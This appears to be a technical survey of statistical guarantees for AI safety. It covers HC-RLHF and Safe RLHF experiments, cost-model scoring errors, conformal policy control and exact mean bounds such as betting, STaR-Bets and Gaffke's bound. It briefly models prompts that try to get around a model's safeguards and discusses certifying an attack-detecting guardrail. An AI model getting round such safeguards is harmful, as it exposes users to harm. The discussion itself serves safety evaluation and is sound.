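Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public data set in which people judged helpfulness and harm separately.

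The HC-RLHF paper measured the failure rate with the smallest model, using a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. Each of the 30 trials used 1,000 training points resampled from the paper's data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so HC-RLHF returned a model in every trial, and none of these models violated the constraint on a large held-out data set.

If the trials were independent, having no failures in 30 would give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the permitted 10%. It wouldn't show that the rate is at most 5%, because a method that fails 5% of the time would still have no failures in 30 trials 21% of the time. Showing a rate of at most 5% would take 59 trials without a failure. But the training sets came from the same data, so the trials are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones.

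A more basic limitation is that none of the candidates violated the limit. The trials therefore support the pessimistic training constraint but provide almost no information about the coverage of the t bound. To check the coverage, the researchers would need candidates slightly over the limit, like the policies in the experiment where Cho and colleagues made every change harmful.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B, using 72,000 training examples, 4,000 safety prompts and one trial at each of five limits. HC-RLHF's models met all five limits, while Safe RLHF's met 0, −4 and −7 but violated −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per limit is too few to estimate a failure rate. The training constraint could explain the difference by itself, because Safe RLHF trains toward an average harm score at the limit and HC-RLHF trains toward one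 well below it.

In both experiments, the researchers measured violations with the same cost model that the algorithm used for training and testing. This is the right way to check the theorem, because the theorem concerns the average of that model's scores, but it can't show whether the answers were less harmful to people. To assess that, they used a separate language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's Llama answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. If the two were equally harmless, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

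### Errors that no bound covers

A confidence bound accounts for the limited number of answers sampled, but not for errors in their harm scores. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords. It scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned picking a lock. They warn that a harmful answer without such words can get a low score. Their own cost model agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. If the other 8% were all harmful answers that it marked as safe, the true harm rate would be 8 percentage points higher than the measured one. More data would tighten the bound but would not correct this error.

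HC-RLHF has a further difficulty, which follows from how its cost model learns. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the probability that people judge answer A more harmful than answer B to

1 / (1 + exp(C(B) − C(A))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the company subtracted 5 from every score, the cost model would predict people's judgments equally well, but a language model with an average cost of 3 would have an average of −2 and pass. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training objective that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues dropped those terms, so nothing in their objective makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful.

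The added terms don't fully solve the problem either. Pandit and colleagues constructed an example with only five answers in which a harmless answer still gets a positive cost because it is slightly worse than the other harmless ones. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the ratio of comparisons to labels grows with the number of answers.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses a related problem with an algorithm that also includes a safety test. The algorithm is meant to guarantee a policy's performance using people's preferences, without direct knowledge of the true reward.

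**Test prompts and deployed prompts.** Suppose 1% of the safety prompts are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, with an average harm score of 20, and the other prompts have an average score of −1. The overall average is −0.79, which is low enough to pass even with Hoeffding's margin of 0.68. If such attempts rise to 5% of prompts after release, the average becomes 0.05 and the unchanged model violates the limit.

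A limit on average harm lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If 80% of a model's answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −10, the average is −1.2, so the model meets a limit of zero although the cost model rates most of its answers as harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and they replace the limit on the average with a penalty for a violation on any prompt.

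The problem also occurs in real models. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a Qwen2.5-3B model with no safety training had an average cost of about zero, yet their cost model rated only 55% of its answers as safe. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports that a model's harm score fell from 0.43 to 0.35 after alignment, while a second score, apparently for the 90th percentile, rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

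Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the original model. They want the new model's cost to be lower at every percentile, and they can give more weight to the highest percentiles. With all the weight on the upper tail, 97% of answers were safe by their cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Other weightings gave between 88% and 96%. The method changes the training objective but doesn't add a confidence bound, and they didn't compare it with HC-RLHF.

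A company could also keep the safety test but use it to bound the rate of severe harm. If 2,302 answers contain no severe harm, the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.1 certifies a rate of at most one in 1,000. The 4,000 prompts in the HC-RLHF experiments would have been enough, provided the cost model could recognize severe harm.

### Controlling expected risk instead

HC-RLHF limits the probability of releasing a model whose average harm is too high, whereas *Conformal Policy Control* limits the expected harm itself. The expectation is over everything random, including the data used to choose the model.

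Two hypothetical companies each repeat their whole procedure 100 times with fresh data. Both want a harm rate of at most 5%, and δ is 0.05.

| | Harm rates of the 100 models | Average | Models over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 at 1%, 10 at 40% | 4.9% | 10 |
| Company B | 96 at 4%, 4 at 60% | 6.2% | 4 |

Company A keeps its expected harm rate within 5% but breaks the high-probability guarantee, because 10% of its models are over the limit. Company B meets the high-probability guarantee, but its expected harm rate is above 5%. Neither guarantee implies the other at the same 5% levels, but each implies a weaker form of the other. By Markov's inequality, an expected harm rate of 0.25% ensures that at most 5% of models exceed a 5% limit. The high-probability guarantee keeps the expected harm rate to at most 9.75%, even if every model over the limit is harmful all the time.

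*Conformal Policy Control* starts with an old model that the company considers safe and limits how far a new model can depart from it.

1. Cap the new model's probability of each answer at β times the old model's probability, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β gives nearly the old model and a large β nearly the new one.
2. Starting with the smallest β, use importance weights to estimate the harm rate from the old model's data. Include one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss.
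3. Raise β until the estimate exceeds the target α, and keep the last value that met it.
4. After release, draw answers from the new model. Accept each with probability β times the old model's probability divided by the new model's, or always if that exceeds 1, and draw again after a rejection.

The imaginary observation replaces a margin and is much smaller. With 1,000 equally weighted yes-or-no labels and a target of 5%, the estimate is (k + 1)/1,001 for k harms, so up to 49 harms are acceptable. The Clopper–Pearson test allowed only 38. A model barely over 5% would produce 49 or fewer harms, and so pass, about 48% of the time. That is far too often for a high-probability test, but it has little effect on the average because the model is only slightly over the limit.

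The guarantee isn't exactly α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β could change, in relative terms, if one observation were different. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem also assumes exact importance weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the researchers approximate them. And since losses must be bounded, a company with a learned cost would still have to clip or squash it.

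In an experiment on medical questions, the researchers used a related method, which also controls expected risk, to filter false claims out of a language model's answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee, and often many more. Part of this advantage comes from its weaker guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would need less data for the same guarantee.

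According to the researchers, the largest practical difference is that their method can make an unsafe model usable by restricting its answers, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify a model or return NSF. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also acts while the model is generating answers, adjusting the balance between reward and cost without changing the model's weights.

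Which guarantee is more useful depends partly on how often the company releases a model. If it retrains every day and harms simply add up, many good days can offset a bad one, so it makes sense to control the average. A company that releases one model for a year has no later releases to offset a bad one, so it has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

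## Exact bounds from betting and from the full sample

Most of the experiments so far compared Student's t with Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein inequality, so they don't show the minimum amount of data a guarantee needs. Unnecessarily loose inequalities require more data, and tighter exact bounds avoid most of that extra data. Figures below without a named source are original calculations.

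### The sharper inequality in Hoeffding's paper

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a tighter inequality than the one that usually carries his name, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) note in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Suppose n independent observations lie between 0 and 1 and have a true mean of m. For any x̄ below m, the probability that the sample average is x̄ or lower is at most

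exp( −n · D(x̄, m) ), where D(x̄, m) = x̄ ln(x̄/m) + (1 − x̄) ln( (1 − x̄)/(1 − m) ).

D is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no variables with means x̄ and m. It is zero when the means are equal and grows as they move apart. The upper bound is the value of m above x̄ at which n · D equals ln(1/δ).

The usual form allows for a variance of 1/4 whatever the mean m is, while the sharper form allows only for m(1 − m), the variance of a yes-or-no variable with the same mean. At a mean of 5%, that is 0.0475.

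For the chatbot with 20 harms in 1,000, the relative-entropy bound is 0.033, compared with 0.059 for the usual form of Hoeffding's bound and 0.029 for Clopper–Pearson. With a limit of 5%, a model can have up to 34 harms and still pass under the relative-entropy bound, instead of 11 under the usual form. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the company would need 247 prompts to pass instead of 1,665. Clopper–Pearson would need about 150.

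On a sample with no harms, the relative-entropy bound equals Clopper–Pearson's exactly, so 59 harmless answers are enough for a 5% limit. No exact test can release a model after fewer answers unless it uses randomization, because a model with a harm rate barely over 5% gives 58 harmless answers in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. The usual form requires 600 answers mostly because its formula is loose. Unlike Clopper–Pearson, the relative-entropy bound also works for graded scores.

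But it doesn't help much if the scores vary far less than yes-or-no labels with the same mean would. In the student-grade example, most paired differences were close to zero, the middle of their possible range, so m(1 − m) is about 1/4. The margin therefore stays at 0.165, almost ten times the t margin.

### Betting against a hypothesized mean

Betting bounds adapt to the variance without using part of δ for a separate variance estimate. To find an upper bound on the mean of a harm score between 0 and 1, the company places imaginary bets against each possible value of the mean.

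1. Choose a possible mean m and start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before looking at the next score, choose a bet λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m). The choice may depend on earlier scores but not on later ones.
3. Look at the score X and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(m − X). A score below m increases the wealth and a score above m reduces it. The limit on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative.
4. Reject m if the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.
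5. Do the same for other values of m. The upper bound is the largest value that the company hasn't rejected.

If m is the true mean, each multiplier has an expected value of 1 however the company chooses its bets, so the expected wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the final wealth is 20 or more is at most 5%. Ville's inequality gives the stronger result that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. The bound is too low only if the company rejects the true mean, so the bound's coverage is at least 95%.

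Suppose four answers have harm scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0, and the company always bets half the maximum. The bet is then 1 for m = 0.5 and 5 for m = 0.9.

| Round | Harm score | Wealth against m = 0.5 | Wealth against m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.40 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.68 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.34 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.02 | 220 |

The company rejects 0.9 after two scores but can't reject 0.5. Its wealth reaches 20 by the fourth round for any m above about 0.79, so that is the upper bound. On the same four scores, the usual Hoeffding bound is 0.89, the relative-entropy bound is 0.83 and the t bound is 0.64.

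According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting. For each m, there is also a constant bet that rejects m on yes-or-no labels exactly when the relative-entropy bound does. On graded scores with the same average, that bet earns at least as much, because the logarithm of the multiplier is a concave function of the score. If the company makes these bets, its bound is therefore never looser than the relative-entropy bound.

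### Choosing the size of the bets

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set the bet for each round to about

√( 2 ln(2/δ) / (n σ̂²) ),

where σ̂² is the variance of the scores so far. They cap it at a half or three quarters of the maximum. Less variable scores lead to larger bets, which reject wrong means sooner. For a two-sided interval, they divide the starting wealth between bets that the mean is higher and bets that it is lower, and call the result a hedged interval.

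Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compared this interval with Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals on simulated data. On low-variance, asymmetric data, the betting intervals were clearly narrower than both. On fair coin tosses, where Hoeffding's assumption about the variance is correct, a version that lets the user stop at any time did about as well as its competitors. They also proved that in large enough samples, suitably chosen bets give narrower intervals than Hoeffding's.

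They also derived a new empirical Bernstein interval by similar methods. Its one-sided margin approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) in large samples, whereas Maurer and Pontil's approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). At δ = 0.05 the new margin is only 10% narrower in the limit, but the difference is larger at ordinary sample sizes because Maurer and Pontil's range term widens their margin. For the 17,321 pairs of students, the new limiting formula gives a margin of 0.023, compared with 0.035 for Maurer and Pontil's inequality and 0.017 for Student's t.

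Betting offers little benefit for yes-or-no labels. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated 200 samples of 200 labels with a true rate of 10%. The average 95% upper bound was 0.187 with Hoeffding's inequality, 0.156 with Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method and 0.143 with Clopper–Pearson. For a sample with exactly 20 harms, the relative-entropy bound would be 0.160 and the t bound 0.135.

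### How STaR-Bets uses the remaining sample

These bets don't depend on how the game has gone so far, which wastes some of the allowed error. A safety test depends only on whether the wealth reached 20, so finishing with 15 is no better than finishing with nothing. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) shows that if the final wealth is always either 0 or 1/δ, the test rejects a true m with probability exactly δ. Any other final wealth makes the test more conservative.

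For example, suppose a gambler has 1 unit and wants to reach 4/3 within two tosses of a fair coin. She first bets 1/3 on heads. If she wins, she stops. If she loses, she bets her remaining 2/3, which would again bring her to 4/3 if she won. She succeeds 3/4 of the time, the most that any strategy can achieve in a fair game. If she always bet a third of her wealth, she would succeed only half the time.

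STaR stands for "sequential target-recalculating". Before each observation, the algorithm recalculates how much the wealth still has to grow and how many observations are left, and bets

√( 2 ln( 1/(δW) ) / (r v) ),

where W is the current wealth, r is the number of observations left and v estimates their average squared distance from m. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 observations and v = 0.02, the first bet is 0.55. If the wealth is still 1 halfway through, the bet rises to 0.77. If it has reached 10, the bet falls to 0.37, and at 20 the betting stops. Voráček and Orabona proved that recalculating the bets in this way never makes the Hoeffding version of the test worse and sometimes makes its interval narrower.

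The experiments tested STaR-Bets on yes-or-no data and on beta distributions, which can take many shapes over values between 0 and 1. Most used δ = 0.05 and 1,000 simulated samples per setting, with 8 to 1,000 observations in each sample. STaR-Bets gave tighter bounds than the hedged interval. Its coverage was mostly indistinguishable from the intended 95%, while the hedged interval's was usually close to 100%. For yes-or-no data, STaR-Bets was often tighter than Clopper–Pearson in small samples, and for beta data its bounds became nearly identical to those of Student's t as the sample grew.

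All of these were lower bounds, whereas a test on harm needs an upper bound, so rare, high harm scores correspond here to data with a long lower tail. On such data, Student's t gave tighter bounds than STaR-Bets, but at least partly because its error rate was well above 5%. On data with a long upper tail, STaR-Bets was usually tighter.

Part of STaR-Bets' advantage over Clopper–Pearson comes from randomization. If the final wealth is 10 and the target is 20, the algorithm rejects m with probability 1/2. This keeps the guarantee, but a model's release can then depend on a random number as well as on its answers. A company would have to draw that number only once, since it could otherwise redraw until the model passed. Voráček and Orabona found that the randomization usually had little effect on STaR-Bets, except in cases like small samples or very low variance.

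### Ranking whole samples

A sample contains much information about its distribution that its mean and variance leave out. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) develops a family of exact bounds that use every observation. The user first chooses a rule for ranking samples from low to high, such as by their average or their sum of squares. For observations between 0 and 1, the calculation then goes as follows.

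1. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them, giving u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. They stand in for the unknown share of the population at or below each observation.
2. For any sorted sample z₁ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, with zₙ₊₁ set to the maximum of 1, calculate 1 − Σ uᵢ(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ). This is the highest population mean that is consistent with those shares.
3. Find the largest value of this expression among all possible samples that rank no higher than the one observed.
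4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile.

The proof resembles the one for Clopper–Pearson but uses a sample's rank instead of the number of harms. It works for any ranking rule that the user fixes in advance. When samples of yes-or-no labels are ranked by their average, the method gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. Ranking samples by Anderson's bound gives a bound that is never looser than Anderson's. If δ is at most 0.5, it is also never looser than Hoeffding's.

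Phan and colleagues compared upper bounds, which a test on harm needs, on three distributions: one uniform, one with a long upper tail and one with a long lower tail. They drew 10,000 samples at each sample size. Their bound was tighter on average than both Hoeffding's and Maurer and Pontil's on all three distributions, and ranking by the sum of squares made it tighter still. In small samples, the Student's t bound was wrong more than 5% of the time on the uniform distribution and the one with a long upper tail.

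The disadvantage is the third step, which requires solving an optimization problem for every set of random numbers. With 50 observations, Phan and colleagues' method took a few seconds per sample. Voráček and Orabona report that the method doesn't scale well to large samples, and that STaR-Bets gave tighter bounds even on the small samples Phan's method was designed for.

### Gaffke's bound

Norbert Gaffke proposed a simpler calculation in 2005. In the form that gives an upper bound on harm, it has three steps.

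1. Add one imaginary observation with the highest possible harm score to the sample.
2. Give the n + 1 scores random weights that add up to 1, with every combination of weights equally likely, and calculate the weighted average.
3. Repeat the second step many times and take the 95th percentile.

This is similar to the percentile bootstrap, which also reweights the sample at random, but the imaginary observation allows for harms that the sample doesn't contain. For 30 harmless answers, the bootstrap bound is 0% and Gaffke's is 9.5%. Gaffke's bound always equals the Clopper–Pearson bound on yes-or-no labels. For the four scores in the betting example, it is 0.69, between the betting bound of 0.79 and the t bound of 0.64.

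In 2021, Phan and colleagues called Gaffke's bound remarkably tight but listed it among the bounds with no proof of coverage. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have since proved it exact at every sample size, and recommends it for bounded scores that take only certain values. Learned-Miller and Thomas had earlier proved this only for yes-or-no data and a closely related case.

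There is little reason to use Phan and colleagues' slower method, because its bound can never be lower than Gaffke's. The method's third step takes the largest value among a set of samples that includes the observed one, and using only the observed sample gives Gaffke's bound. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves more generally that no exact bound that ranks samples in the same order as Gaffke's can be tighter. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) shows that a better rule exists, but it improves on Gaffke's only in exceptional cases and doesn't yet give a generally useful tighter interval.

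### What these bounds still require

All of these upper bounds still need a known maximum. In the earlier example with catastrophic answers scored as 100, a sample of 1,000 harmless answers gives an upper bound of 0.30 with Gaffke's method and 0.86 with the empirical Bernstein inequality, both far above the limit of 0.05. With Gaffke's method, the company would need 5,990 harmless answers to pass, and no exact test without randomization could pass it with fewer. Neither betting nor Gaffke's method needs a maximum for a lower bound on a quantity that is never negative, such as the weighted returns in mountain car.

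Betting allows the distribution to change between observations, as long as each one has the same expected value given the earlier ones. Gaffke's bound requires independent observations, and its guarantee covers the average of their means only if those means are equal. If a company tests 500 medical prompts and 500 legal prompts with different harm rates, the theorem ensures only that the upper bound covers the lower rate. Drawing each prompt at random from the combined population avoids the problem.

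Betting bounds also depend on the order of the observations, unlike Gaffke's bound. Voráček and Orabona showed this dependence by shuffling the same data 1,000 times. A company therefore has to fix the order without looking at the scores, because trying several orders and keeping the lowest bound would invalidate the guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the final wealth over many random orders, which is valid by Markov's inequality. For their empirical Bernstein interval, they found that averaging neither helped nor hurt.

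Most of these methods take little computing time. The relative-entropy bound requires solving one equation, and betting requires one pass through the data for each candidate mean on a grid. Gaffke's bound for 1,000 scores requires about ten million random weights, which a computer can generate quickly.

The remaining difference from Student's t depends on the method. Voráček and Orabona proved that the margin of the basic version of their algorithm, without target recalculation, approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). At δ = 0.05 this is 49% wider than the t margin, so matching the t margin takes 2.2 times as much data. The simulations suggest that recalculating the target removes most of this difference, but the researchers say that how much it helps is still an open theoretical question. The width of Gaffke's interval has been proved to approach that of an interval based on the normal distribution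 with a known variance, so in large samples an exact guarantee for bounded scores needs almost no extra data.

### Tests that use the tighter bounds

No published Seldonian algorithm appears to use a betting bound, Gaffke's bound or the method of Phan and colleagues in its safety test. Chittepu and colleagues used Student's t in 2025 and offered only Hoeffding's inequality as an exact alternative. Several papers from 2026 do use tighter exact bounds for similar decisions.

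*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method similar to a safety test. A guardrail is a language model that checks inputs for attacks, and the method searches for instructions that help it detect them. It generates the instructions using one part of the data, then uses a separate part to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks missed.

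Two other methods use betting. One, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), replaces a language model's confidence score only if a bet shows that the replacement has a lower squared error. With H candidate replacements, the bettor's wealth has to reach H/δ. Restricting the candidates shrinks the range of the difference in squared error. If a new score never differs from the old one by more than 0.1, their squared errors never differ by more than 0.19. The 0.1 limit has to hold for every possible input, not just those in the sample.

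*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) repeatedly tests thresholds that determine when a language model may act. A threshold becomes available once a bet against the hypothesis that it is unsafe has earned enough. The paper's theorem limits the chance of certifying a threshold before it is safe, provided that thresholds that become safe stay safe for the rest of the period.

Selective classifiers, which answer some inputs and decline others, provide the most direct comparisons. The test picks the most permissive cutoff that keeps an upper bound on the error rate among answered inputs within a limit. If no cutoff passes, the system answers nothing, much as a safety test returns NSF. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that, on a small data set with a 10% limit, the system could answer 18.5% of inputs with a betting bound but only 3.4% with Hoeffding's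 inequality. With a 20% limit, the shares were 41.1% and 14.4%.

Zhou and Wang ran a similar comparison with 200 labeled examples and δ = 0.1, which they divided among 200 possible cutoffs. With δ divided this way, certifying a 10% error limit takes 380 answers without an error using Hoeffding's inequality and 73 using Clopper–Pearson. Under Hoeffding's inequality, 200 examples are therefore too few even for a perfect classifier. In simulations where 10% of all inputs were errors, the system answered 54.5% of inputs with Clopper–Pearson, 49.4% with betting and none with Hoeffding's inequality. None of the three methods exceeded the error limit in any of the 2,700 simulated runs.

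The researchers then calibrated the system on three groups of inputs and tested it on three others, again with a limit of 10%. The error rate exceeded the limit in 27% of runs with Clopper–Pearson and 16% with betting. It never exceeded the limit when they mixed the six groups at random.
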